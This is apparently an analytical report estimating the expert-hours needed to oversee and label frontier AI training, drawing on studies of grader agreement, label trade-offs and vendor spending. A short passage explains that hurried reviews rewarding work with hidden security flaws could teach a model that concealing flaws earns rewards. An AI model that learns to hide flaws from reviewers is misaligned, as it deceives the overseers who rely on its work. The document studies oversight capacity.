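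Experts agree less when they have to set the grading standard themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics for answers to business cases, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points. On one case, the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

Experts can disagree even in research mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't. In First Proof's second round, two or three specialists refereed each of 39 AI-written solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes how researchers later turned these into a test for automatic proof checkers. They dropped one of the four AI systems because its proofs had so many errors, which left about 30 solutions, and then kept only those on which the referees agreed. Sixteen solutions remained, and 13 of them were flawed. Some of the disagreement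 may have been about how serious a gap was, since the referees had four grades to choose from, but a developer who relied on one referee per proof would still have received noisy grades.

### When the experts' answer is wrong

Agreement among experts doesn't make them right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and answers, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and in each of these cases the model's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50. An automated analysis also found two problems whose wording left a convention open, so the answer key had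 to allow for more than one choice.

If the original key had been used in training, it would have penalised the model for correct answers. Asking more specialists to approve the key might not have helped, because a reader can easily miss a mistake in a plausible derivation. Solving each problem again from scratch is safer, but at eight hours per answer, a key with 1,000 answers would take 8,000 hours. If a strong model disagreed with 100 of the answers, rechecking only those would take 800 hours.

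That shortcut finds errors only where the model and the answer key differ, so it misses any mistake they share. It also works best in fields like physics, where an expert who rechecks the work can usually find the faulty line. Two lawyers whose assessment of a contract's risk differs from a model's may have no comparable error to find.

In formal mathematics, machines can do the repeated reviews. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and several independently written proof checkers had accepted it. Two organisations that support the Lean proof language certified both the proof and the formal statement. None of this involved journal refereeing. Separately written checkers are unlikely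 to share a bug, which makes them more independent than most panels of experts, and each additional check takes almost no human time.

### The overhead factor

Published projects often describe the work that surrounds the judging in detail but hardly ever say how many hours it took.

Recruiting experts can take a lot of staff time. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years' experience, a video interview, a background check, a training session and a quiz, and selected fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks. If staff spent an hour on each applicant, each recruit would take more than ten hours of staff time before starting work.

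New reviewers then need training. The two graders in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), a study of how people read poems, had two-hour sessions on pilot data before scoring began. They later agreed 85.4% of the time on which features of a poem readers had correctly identified. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on AI security, gave each of its 32 annotators a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95%, and all of them passed. The annotators completed these 3,200 practice items before classifying 824 papers, each read by two people. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts graded 108 solutions as a pilot and discussed their disagreements before the main work started.

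Guidelines need further attention after that. First Proof's referees asked where "minor revisions" ended and "major revisions" began, and the editors defined a revision as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make it without checking the result. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately for the third round, which should keep disputes about style from being mistaken for disputes about the mathematics.

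The number of extra reviews needed for adjudication, or settling disagreements, depends on how often experts agree. If two experts judge each of 100 items and agree on 71, a third has to judge the other 29. That adds 29 reviews to the original 200, or about 15%. At the 90% agreement that the security survey's annotators reached, adjudication adds 5%. An estimate can count these extra reviews under redundancy or overhead, but not both.

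Some work never produces a usable label. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded AI proofs, could abstain or report a malformed problem, and they marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain. Stricter rules waste far more work. The researchers kept only the First Proof solutions on which referees agreed, which meant refereeing almost two proofs for each one kept. Work is also lost in preparation. Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 past projects from freelancers and used 207 in the final set.

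None of these projects reports how much fatigue affects reviewers. Tired reviewers work more slowly and make more mistakes, so counting hours captures only part of the effect. Software can reduce the workload. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* said that AI-written summaries of possible problems in each proof made them noticeably faster and more accurate. But if every judge reads the same summary, they may all miss the problems it leaves out.

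The table gives an illustrative overhead for experts who each spend 100 hours judging, with two experts per item. Only the adjudication figure comes from measured data, and it still assumes the third review takes as long as the first two.

| Supporting work | Hours per 100 hours of judging | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tests | 10 | Guess: one hour for each of ten applicants per recruit |
| Training and practice items | 5 | Guess: a two-hour session plus a test |
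| Guidelines and questions | 5 | Guess |
| Adjudication | 15 | Calculated from 70.8% agreement |
| Discarded work | 10 | Guess: between the 3% and the near-half reported |
| Fatigue and breaks | 10 | Guess |
| Total | 55 | Overhead factor of 1.55 |

First Proof provides a rough check on the combined hours for review, redundancy and overhead. Thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions. At eight hours a day, that is 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. This excludes the time editors spent turning the reports into verdicts and the several rounds of invitations needed to find referees.

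How long each expert stays matters more than most of the guesses in the table, because recruitment and training take the same time however much work follows. If each expert judged for only 10 hours, recruitment and training would rise from 15 hours per 100 hours of judging to 150, and the overhead factor would be 2.9. If each stayed for 1,000 hours, the factor would be about 1.4. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* envisages perhaps thousands to tens of thousands of people making millions to tens of millions of short judgments, or about 1,000 each. At two minutes per judgment, each person would work for 33 hours, and 15 hours of recruitment and training would add 45% to that time.

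## Fewer, more careful labels instead of many quick ones

A developer with a fixed number of expert-hours has to choose between collecting more labels and spending more time on each, a trade-off that is obscured when the two are estimated separately. Assuming one reviewer per item and ignoring overhead, 100,000 hours are enough for 200,000 labels at half an hour each, 20,000 at five hours, or 2,000 at fifty hours.

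Published projects have mostly chosen many quick labels. Shlegeris suggests in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that this could change if larger models learn more from each label in reinforcement learning. The best plan for the first models powerful enough to transform society might then be "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use now, a possibility he thinks people often neglect. He pictures researchers who can label a few cases themselves, but only slowly and at great expense. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, already present a similar problem, because researchers can devise them but each one takes a long time.

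Greenblatt makes a related suggestion in the Redwood Research post on handing safety work over to AI, but notes that general improvements in sample efficiency would also make the model more capable. Greenblatt would rather not have a more capable model when handing over the work.

There is some evidence that larger models do learn more from each example in reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems with pass-or-fail rewards. The error rate fell in proportion to D^(−k), where D is the number of problems and k measures how fast the model learns. For a model of size S,

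k = K / (1 + S₀/S)

K is the highest value k can reach, and S₀ is the model size at which k is half of K. At four times S₀, k reaches 80% of K, and at nine times S₀, it reaches 90%. The gains shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. Larger models therefore need fewer labels, but this advantage may level off before it is large enough to justify fifty-hour reviews.

### An experiment with cheap and expensive labels

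Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured the trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The correct answers served as high-quality labels. The cheap, "weak" labels were predictions from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model that they had first trained on the task.

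They trained the model they wanted to improve, the much larger Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on a separate set of high-quality ones. They set the price of a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, so giving up one high-quality label paid for ten weak ones. The $1 stands for whatever a high-quality label actually costs, which would be far more in the cases they care about.

In the main example, which averages five tasks, the best plan depended on the budget:

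- up to $64, spend everything on weak labels
- from $256 to $512, buy a mixture
- from $1,024, spend everything on high-quality labels

At the smallest budgets, the model had so much to learn about the task that it learned more from ten weak labels than from one high-quality label. At larger budgets, it had little left to learn from weak labels, so high-quality labels became the better purchase. Once the developer could afford enough high-quality labels to finish the training, weak labels no longer helped.

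Mallen and Belrose also put two labelled examples in each prompt (few-shot prompting), which raised accuracy by up to five percentage points at the same cost. The table gives their averages for three of the tasks.

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak labels as a share of all labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
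| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

With a $65 budget, the two examples gave most of the improvement that quadrupling the budget would have. The accuracy of their labels hardly mattered, although the accuracy of the training labels mattered a great deal. The examples probably helped by showing the model which task it was doing, so that training could draw on what the model had already learned.

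The last column counts labels, not money. At a budget of $257, weak labels make up 90% of the total but use a little under half the money. At $1,025, they make up 30% of the total and use only about 4% of the money, so this result nearly agrees with the main example, in which the best plan at that budget was to buy no weak labels.

Mallen and Belrose ran a similar test on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, to see whether model size changes the trade-off. Training on 256 or 1,024 high-quality labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but it brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the smallest training set OpenAI allowed. This fits Shlegeris's suggestion, since the larger models needed fewer labels before quality mattered more than quantity. The evidence is weak, though, because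 OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4o-mini in ways that made these questions easy for it.

### From yes-or-no questions to expert work

The experiment's dollar amounts are fictional, so they can be converted to expert hours. If the $1 label stands for a fifty-hour expert review, 100,000 hours equal a budget of $2,000. That is above the $1,024 threshold, so a developer who took the experiment literally would use only careful labels.

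But the threshold applies to one narrow task. Suppose the developer is training a model for 40 professions and labels for one don't help with another. Each profession then gets the equivalent of $50, and going by the same experiment, the developer should spend all of it on quick labels. With 20 professions, each gets $100, which falls between the budgets at which quick labels alone did best and those at which a mixture did. The best choice therefore depends on how much labels for one kind of work help with another. Tan and colleagues found that training on maths helped with other maths problems but made almost no difference to code or general science questions, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

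Long agent work also differs from yes-or-no classification because an agent with a month-long project has to find a good course of action among a huge number, rather than choose between two answers. Mallen and Belrose warn that their results may not hold in such settings. They expect the results to hold best when training brings out knowledge a model already has, so it's unclear what happens when experts have to teach it something new. They also didn't test whether any of their methods could exceed 99% accuracy, which a developer might want before trusting a model with dangerous work.

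The weak labels came from a small model, which makes different mistakes from a hurried expert. Random errors partly cancel out over many labels, but a consistent preference for polished reports with hidden flaws doesn't. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that training on systematically biased labels doesn't lead to the right answer, no matter how many there are. Adding a second source of labels doesn't generally solve the problem if that source is biased too.

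Quick labels are more useful if a developer can tell which ones to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that learns when to trust a weak teacher. In strategy games, models trained on the labels it kept did better than models trained on an equal number of correct labels in 8 of 12 comparisons. Training the filter takes some correct labels, so this method also combines a few good labels with many quick ones. Games suit it because they have definite results to check the teacher against, while a legal strategy or research plan may not have a definite result for years.

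### Small, carefully chosen training sets

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gain from a small dataset. Four PhD students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research tasks, repeating each task until an attempt succeeded. The researchers then trained GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on complete records of the successful attempts. Its score on a test of similar tasks rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised it only to 47.8%.

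At fifty hours each, 78 demonstrations would take 3,900 hours, or 3.9% of a 100,000-hour budget. The larger model gained 28 points from these examples and a 106-billion-parameter version gained 17, as one would also expect if Shlegeris's suggestion is right.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the number of examples, because the larger dataset came from a different source. A third dataset, with only 260 examples, lowered the score to 29.2%, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee a better score. The training and test tasks may also have been very similar. The paper's sample training request is for a browser version of the board game Gomoku, which is one of the ten test tasks. On other tests, run without the special software tools used in training, the average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. The 78 examples seem to have taught the model a particular way of working more than they raised its general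 ability.

Other projects also get good results from small sets, but software does much of the selecting. The CodeArts Model Team's *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) used a statistical filter and then a language model to pick out the useful parts of coding agents' work. With fewer than 1,000 examples, one large model produced apps that compiled 61% of the time, a relative improvement of 43%. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), a selected set of tasks led to a score of 27.2%, compared with 21.0% for the full pool of 21,000 tasks.

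The second paper's explanation is that, in this kind of training, a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from the differences between their scores. In the selected set, 71% of the groups of attempts had useful score differences, compared with 38% in the full pool. Choosing tasks of the right difficulty can therefore reduce the number of labels without experts spending longer on each one.

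The variety of examples also matters. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of 100 to 500 puzzles. Sets of mixed difficulty were up to five times as sample-efficient as sets of easy puzzles. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a paper on search engines, reports that a fixed number of labels worked better when spread across more queries than when used to label more relevant passages for each query. Both results are evidence against spending a whole budget on studying a few similar cases in depth.

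### Spending 100,000 hours in two ways

A simple model of error shows what the choice between 200,000 half-hour labels and 2,000 fifty-hour labels depends on. Suppose a trained model's error rate is

error = b + 1/√(e × n)

Here n is the number of labels, e is sample efficiency relative to a baseline, and b is the error that remains because reviewers consistently get certain things wrong. The square root is an assumption based on how random error shrinks as a survey's sample grows.

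With e = 1, the second term is 0.2 percentage points for the quick labels and 2.2 for the careful ones. Careful labels are better if the extra 49.5 hours per review reduce b by more than 2 points. If a larger model learns ten times as much from each label, both values shrink by a factor of about 3.2, and a reduction of just over 0.6 points is enough. This illustrates Shlegeris's argument that a model that learns better loses less by having few labels, so a larger share of its remaining error comes from reviewers' mistakes.

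Many quick labels cover rare situations better than a few careful ones. If a situation comes up in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, 200,000 randomly chosen labels will include about 20 examples of it, while a set of 2,000 has an 82% chance of including none. A developer who knows about the situation can add examples on purpose, but this doesn't work for situations nobody has thought of.

Finding an example is useful only if the reviewer recognises the problem. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pieces of work contains a subtle security flaw, which a half-hour review catches 5% of the time and a fifty-hour review 80% of the time. In 100,000 hours, quick reviews would cover 200 flawed pieces and catch 10, while careful reviews would cover two and catch one or two. Quick reviews find more flaws unless they are less than a hundredth as likely as careful reviews to catch a given flaw.

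For training, though, the 190 flaws that the quick reviewers miss also matter. The work containing them gets good scores, so the model is rewarded for hidden flaws 19 times for each time it is penalized. It could learn that such flaws are acceptable or, worse, that hiding them earns rewards. Two thousand careful labels would give a much weaker signal, but that signal would discourage hidden flaws.

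Collecting 200,000 quick labels is better if reviewers can see most of what matters in half an hour, their mistakes are largely random, and the model has to handle many kinds of work where learning one helps little with the others. Collecting 2,000 careful labels is better only if important flaws take many hours to find, the model already has most of the relevant skill, and either what it learns carries over widely or the developer knows which cases to include.

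A developer can use both careful and quick labels. For example, an expert could spend fifty hours on a change to a bank's security code and half an hour on a change to its website's colours. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats dividing a budget between label types with different prices as an optimisation problem. Its method sets the probability that each item receives each type of label to make the final estimate as precise as possible for the budget.

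The mixture may not have to be exact. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, divided fixed budgets of up to 15,000 examples between demonstrations and data for reinforcement learning. For most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits gave results within 10% of the best. In tests of models with up to 14 billion parameters, good splits for small models usually worked for larger ones too. But the study varied the kind of label rather than the care that went into it. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, the best balance of quantity and quality did shift with model size, so a developer who tested it only on a small model might buy too many quick labels.

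### Labels that arrive late

Slow reviews also limit how often a model can learn from its reviewers. Under either plan, 64 experts working 40 hours a week would finish the 100,000 hours in about 39 weeks. If the developer updates the model each time all 64 have completed a label, the quick labels allow 3,125 updates and the careful ones only 31. With 2,000 experts, the careful labels would take little more than a week, but every expert would be reviewing the same early version of the model.

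Updating a model frequently as labels arrive can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues updated a 9-billion-parameter model after every 64 preferences. With fewer than 20,000 preferences, it matched a model trained on 200,000 collected in advance. Part of the gain came from choosing pairs of answers that the reward model was uncertain about, which also requires labels to arrive during training. Another AI model simulated the human preferences, so the study didn't test whether human reviewers could keep up. The researchers' projection that a million labels could match the results of a billion goes far beyond what they tested.

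Training can also continue while reviewers work, but the labels then describe outputs from an older version of the model. *DORA* (2026) reports that short delays do almost no harm. The model's success rate rose by about 0.11 percentage points per update, so using data that was three updates old could lower the success rate by at most about 0.34 points. Longer delays are riskier. In tests reported in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), a model made 4, 8 or 16 updates from each batch of its outputs before producing new ones. Average accuracy fell as the number of updates rose, with all three training methods tested. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that a model can still learn from old outputs if the training method suppresses the particular updates that make learning unstable.

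These delays are tiny compared with the delay from a fifty-hour review. If a run makes an update every five minutes, a label that takes half an hour arrives six updates late. A fifty-hour label takes an expert more than a working week, and by then the model has been updated more than 2,000 times. Developers would have to pause training or rely on an increasingly outdated reward model while they wait.

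Careful answer keys and rubrics avoid this problem because they aren't tied to one version of the model. A model can also train on the same tasks many times. Tan and colleagues found that training on a small set of maths problems 25 times worked about as well as using new problems, but 100 times led the model to overfit, meaning it did worse on problems it hadn't seen. A developer could spend 50,000 hours on 1,000 fifty-hour answer keys before training starts, and keep the other 50,000 for 100,000 quick judgments of the model's latest outputs.

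## Hours implied by current spending and workforces

Developers don't publish how many expert-hours they buy. Reporters, investors and data companies have published figures for spending, pay and headcounts, though, and these give a count of hours that needs no guess about the number of labels or the time each one takes:

hours = spending × share paid to workers ÷ hourly pay

Perrigo (2025), in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, an article in Time, reported that each leading AI company was spending around $1 billion a year on human data. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile written for investors, puts contractors' pay at 60–70% of what Mercor's customers spend. With 70% and a round $100 an hour:

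$1,000,000,000 × 0.7 ÷ $100 = 7,000,000 hours

That is about 3,900 person-years. At 60% it would be 6 million hours, so the share matters much less than the other two inputs.

The $1 billion figure comes from Garrett Lord, chief executive of Handshake, which sells such data and benefits if the market looks large. Sales figures suggest it was too high for 2025. Scale AI, then the leading vendor, expected to sell $2 billion that year, and The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* implies that Mercor sold about $360 million. If six developers had each spent $1 billion, more than half of the money would have had to go to other vendors or to the developers' own staff. The figure is more plausible now, since Sacra estimates that by the end of October 2026 customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year at Mercor alone. Either way, $1 billion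 is far above the $30 million that Hilton's 1% would allow on a $3 billion training run.

### What an hour of expert work costs

The $100 rate is close to what vendors advertise for scientists. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compiles pay rates from data companies' job boards. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median was $90 an hour for maths and science roles open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance, the medians ran from $24 at one company to $300 at another. In October, PYMNTS reported offers of $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

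The table covers roles in all countries. Its last column shows how many hours $700 million, the workers' share of $1 billion, would buy at each end of the range.

| Field | Lowest and highest company medians, per hour | Hours for $700 million |
|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 and $141 | 35 million and 5 million |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 and $180 | 19 million and 3.9 million |
| Finance and accounting | $18 and $180 | 39 million and 3.9 million |
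| Software and IT | $30 and $110 | 23 million and 6.4 million |

Some of the gap comes from companies hiring in different countries. Actual pay may also be lower than advertised. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. Nearly all of those at Mercor said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. Katya, the former journalist whose first two projects were described earlier, later got a job similar to the first project that paid $8 an hour less.

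The rate in the formula has to be total pay divided by total hours, which can be far below the average of the advertised rates. Suppose half of the $700 million goes to attorneys at $400 an hour and half to people who tag videos at $20 an hour. The attorneys work 875,000 hours and the taggers 17.5 million, or about 18.4 million in total. Dividing $700 million by $210, the average of the two rates, gives only 3.3 million hours, which is less than a fifth of the real total but almost four times the attorneys' hours. A developer's spending is therefore little help in estimating expert-hours unless the split between expensive and cheap work is also known.

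### What it would cost to replace two datasets

Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang work from the other direction in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, starting with the size of two training sets. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 items for reinforcement learning. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns plain-language questions into database queries, used 600. Zhu and Kang assume that a person could produce each item for $100:

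140,000 × $100 = $14 million

600 × $100 = $60,000

The computing for the two training runs cost about $500,000 and $360, so the data would have cost 28 and 167 times as much. Even if the $100 figure is ten times too high, the data would still have cost more than the computing in both cases.

Zhu and Kang give no hourly wage. If the full $100 for each item goes to a worker who earns $100 an hour, each item takes an hour, and the two sets take 140,000 and 600 hours. At the $90 median for maths and science, the sets take about 156,000 and 670 hours. At $120, the top advertised rate for software engineers, they take about 117,000 and 500. If a vendor keeps 30% of the price, all these estimates fall by 30%.

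These are replacement costs, meaning what a developer would pay if people made every item from scratch. There is no evidence that MiniMax spent $14 million on data. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that the items could have come from another model, in which case the human hours might be close to zero.

For current frontier models, however, $100 an item may be much too low. SemiAnalysis' *the future of meta superintelligence* reports that experts now spend most of their time making tasks hard enough for a model to learn from. Mechanize, the company where Barnett and colleagues work, expects one good task a week from software engineers who earn more than $400,000 a year. Over a 45-week year, that is at least $8,900 per task. A set of 140,000 such tasks would take 5.6 million hours and cost more than $1.2 billion in salaries. A developer would probably buy far fewer and let the model attempt each one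 many times.

The most quoted result from Zhu and Kang is that human data cost 3.1 times as much as computing across the industry in 2024. Their data figure is the revenue of the main labelling companies, which includes every project for every customer. Their computing figure covers only the final training runs of about six well-known models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and leaves out experiments and the cost of building data centres. Counting both costs on the same basis would give a lower ratio, possibly below 1. The 3.1 ratio therefore can't be used to work out how much human labour went into any one model.

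### Mercor's 30,000 workers

Headcounts offer a check that doesn't depend on a developer's budget. According to Dzieza, Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Mercor also told Fortune that it had hired 30,000 contractors over a year, but that is a different measure. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026), describes a network of more than five million experts, so fewer than one in a hundred of them work in a given week.

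Mercor doesn't seem to publish the average hours per person, but its pay figures imply one. Mercor advertises an average rate of $90 an hour and total payouts of more than $4 million a day:

$4,000,000 ÷ $90 ≈ 44,000 hours a day

Over a year that comes to about 16 million hours. Spread across 30,000 people, it is a little over 10 hours a week each.

| Basis for hours per person | Hours a week | Total hours a year for 30,000 people |
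|---|---|---|
| Payouts divided by average rate | 10 | 16 million |
| One part-time listing, for a food expert | 20 | 31 million |
| Mercor's default weekly limit | 40 | 62 million |

The 10-hour figure is the best of the three, because the other two come from a listing for a single job and a limit that is only a maximum. But it could be too high or too low. In an earlier advertisement, Mercor said that more than 30,000 experts were earning over $3 million a day in total, which at $90 an hour is about 8 hours a week each. If the workforce has grown since then, the same payouts are spread across more people, and the average is below 10 hours. If the $90 is an average over contracts instead of hours, large low-paid projects would make the true number of hours higher, as in the example of the attorneys and the taggers.

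Ten hours a week also fits how irregularly the work arrives. Dzieza describes a cycle in which a developer finds that its model is weak at, for example, chemistry, and a vendor hires chemists to produce a batch of data. Work then stops until the developer has seen how the batch affects the model. Workers may wait weeks for a project to restart, then have to start as soon as tasks appear, because others will take them within minutes.

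Mercor's revenue gives totals of a similar size. The Information reports $614 million in the first half of 2026, which at a 70% share and $90 an hour pays for about 4.8 million hours, or 9.6 million a year. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that annualised revenue, which usually means one month's sales multiplied by twelve, passed $2 billion in June. That would pay for 15.6 million hours, and Sacra's $3 billion for October would pay for 23 million. The three estimates differ mainly because Mercor was growing so fast, and only the first covers hours that customers had already bought.

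Even those figures count only paid hours. Mercor uses software that tracks working time to the second, and some of the workers Dzieza interviewed switched it off when they ran over the target for a task, then finished unpaid. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. An estimate of review time based on the vendor's records would be too low for work like this.

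### How much of this is oversight

Seven million hours a year is nearly ten times the 720,000 that four runs would take in the earlier example. But those hours include a lot besides expert judgment of a model's work.

Many of these hours go into writing material for models to train on. Dzieza describes one kind of project in which lawyers, bankers or consultants spend days playing the staff of an invented company. They produce a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts, which a second team uses to write requests that a model will fail. Other people write ideal answers, or spell out each step of their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot. H includes the hours spent writing rubrics for such tasks but not those spent producing the invented company's documents, even though the same person may do both in one afternoon and charge the same rate.

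Some of the work needs no specialist knowledge. About 5,000 people joined a Mercor project for Meta that involved tagging what appeared in Instagram videos. It paid $21 an hour until Mercor closed it and invited the workers to do the same job for $16. Those 5,000 people are a sixth of the weekly workforce that Mercor reports, so in any week when they all worked, counting everyone on the platform as an expert would substantially overstate the number of experts. If they each worked 10 hours a week, they would add 2.6 million hours over a year, with little expert judgment involved.

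The hours are also spread across many models. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. The Information names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab among them. That revenue would have paid for about 4.4 million hours. If those five companies had bought all of those hours in equal parts, each would have received about 870,000 in six months for all its models and experiments. Foody also wants to sell much more to ordinary companies that adapt open models to their own work.

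No developer has published how its human-data budget divides between judging, writing and simpler labelling. If a tenth of the 7 million hours went to expert judgments and rubrics, which is only a guess, a developer would have 700,000 a year, almost enough for the four runs in the example. Budget would therefore not be the obstacle at that scale, though other assumptions produce some totals above the full 7 million. Whatever the budget, finding enough people could still be hard in a field with few qualified experts.

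Outside scrutiny of developers involves far fewer people. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. If all six work full time, they put in about 11,000 hours a year, or 1/650 of the hours that $1 billion buys. They examine the company and its models and report their findings, so they don't need to label training data. If they tried to review all 5.3 million episodes in a run the size of R1-Zero's over a year, they could spend about seven seconds on each.

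## A worked estimate and its sensitivity to each assumption

Seven million expert-hours, roughly what $1 billion buys in a year, would be plenty for some plausible training runs and far too little for others. An estimate needs a range for each of the four factors, rather than a single guess, to show which runs those hours would cover. The estimate below is meant to illustrate this and is not a forecast.

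| Factor | 90% range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels, N | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 31,600 |
| Review time, t | 0.5 to 50 hours | 5 hours |
| Redundancy, r | 1 to 5 reviewers | 2.24 |
| Overhead factor, o | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.73 |

A 90% range should contain the true value nine times out of ten. These four ranges are judgments informed by published label counts, review times and staffing arrangements, most of which come from ordinary contractors or from tests of finished models. The lowest label count is below that of most published projects, to allow for models that learn much more from each label.

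*Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for risk assessors, separates variability, meaning real differences between cases, from uncertainty, meaning lack of knowledge about them. The range for review time, 0.5 to 50 hours, expresses uncertainty about the average over a whole run, not variability between individual reviews. The ranges also include variability between models, because a model for customer service and a model for drug research would need different amounts of oversight.

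### Multiplying the ranges

The calculation treats each factor as log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A value ten times the median is then as likely as one-tenth of the median, which suits a quantity known only to within a factor of ten or more. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* explains that products often take this shape because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Four factors are too few to rely on that tendency, so the log-normal shape is an assumption.

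The median of a log-normal factor is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range, the square root of their product. To estimate Chile's population, for example, one could take a million as much too low and a hundred million as much too high, and settle on ten million. For the label count:

√(1,000 × 1,000,000) ≈ 31,600

Multiplying the four medians gives the median total:

31,600 × 5 × 2.24 × 1.73 ≈ 610,000 hours

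That is about 340 person-years. For the range around it, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *expected value and uncertainty without full monte carlo*, gives a formula that works by hand. Let w be the high end of a factor's range divided by the low end, so that w is 1,000 for the label count, 100 for review time, 5 for redundancy and about 2.1 for overhead. If the factors are independent, the same ratio for the total is

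W = e^√(ln(w₁)² + ln(w₂)² + ln(w₃)² + ln(w₄)²)

W = e^√(6.91² + 4.61² + 1.61² + 0.73²) = e^8.49 ≈ 4,900

The 90% range for the total is about 9,000 to 43 million hours, or 5 to 24,000 person-years. The median, 610,000 hours, is in the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale. The top of the range is 4,900 times the bottom, so the ends are the median divided by 70 and multiplied by 70, the square root of 4,900.

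Multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends gives a range of 600 hours to 625 million hours, which is much too wide for a 90% range. If the factors are independent, the total has a better than 99% chance of falling inside it, because all four would rarely be at the same extreme together, and a high guess for one partly cancels a low guess for another. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Risk Guesstimation from Factor Ranges* credits this cancelling for the success of back-of-the-envelope estimates. Errors cancel less when the guesses share a source of error, as these might, because the evidence for several of them comes from the same few published projects.

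The opposite mistake is to use only the medians. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how badly this can mislead. The paradox is that the galaxy seems empty, although with so many stars it ought to contain other civilisations. In the paper's toy example, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each of 100 billion stars. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the galaxy should have about 100 inhabited systems, and the chance that it is empty is less than 1 in 10⁴³. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, still averaging 0.1, the chance that the galaxy is empty rises to 21%.

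The same thing happens on a smaller scale with expert-hours. Using the ranges gives a 17% chance that one run needs more than 7 million hours, the amount that $1 billion buys. A developer who used only the medians would get 610,000 hours, less than a tenth of that amount, and might conclude that it could easily afford the oversight.

### Label count has the most influence

Doubling any of the four factors doubles the total, so they differ only in how far their true values might be from their medians. The label count could be 30 times its median and still be within its range, while overhead could be only 1.4 times its median.

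Variance measures how spread out a quantity is. When independent factors are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add, so each factor contributes a share of the variance in the logarithm of the total. The label count's share is 6.91² divided by the sum of all four squares, or 66%.

| Factor | Total with this factor at its low end | Total with this factor at its high end | Share of variance in log hours |
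|---|---|---|---|
| Label count | 19,000 | 19 million | 66% |
| Review time | 61,000 | 6.1 million | 29% |
| Redundancy | 270,000 | 1.4 million | 4% |
| Overhead | 420,000 | 880,000 | 1% |

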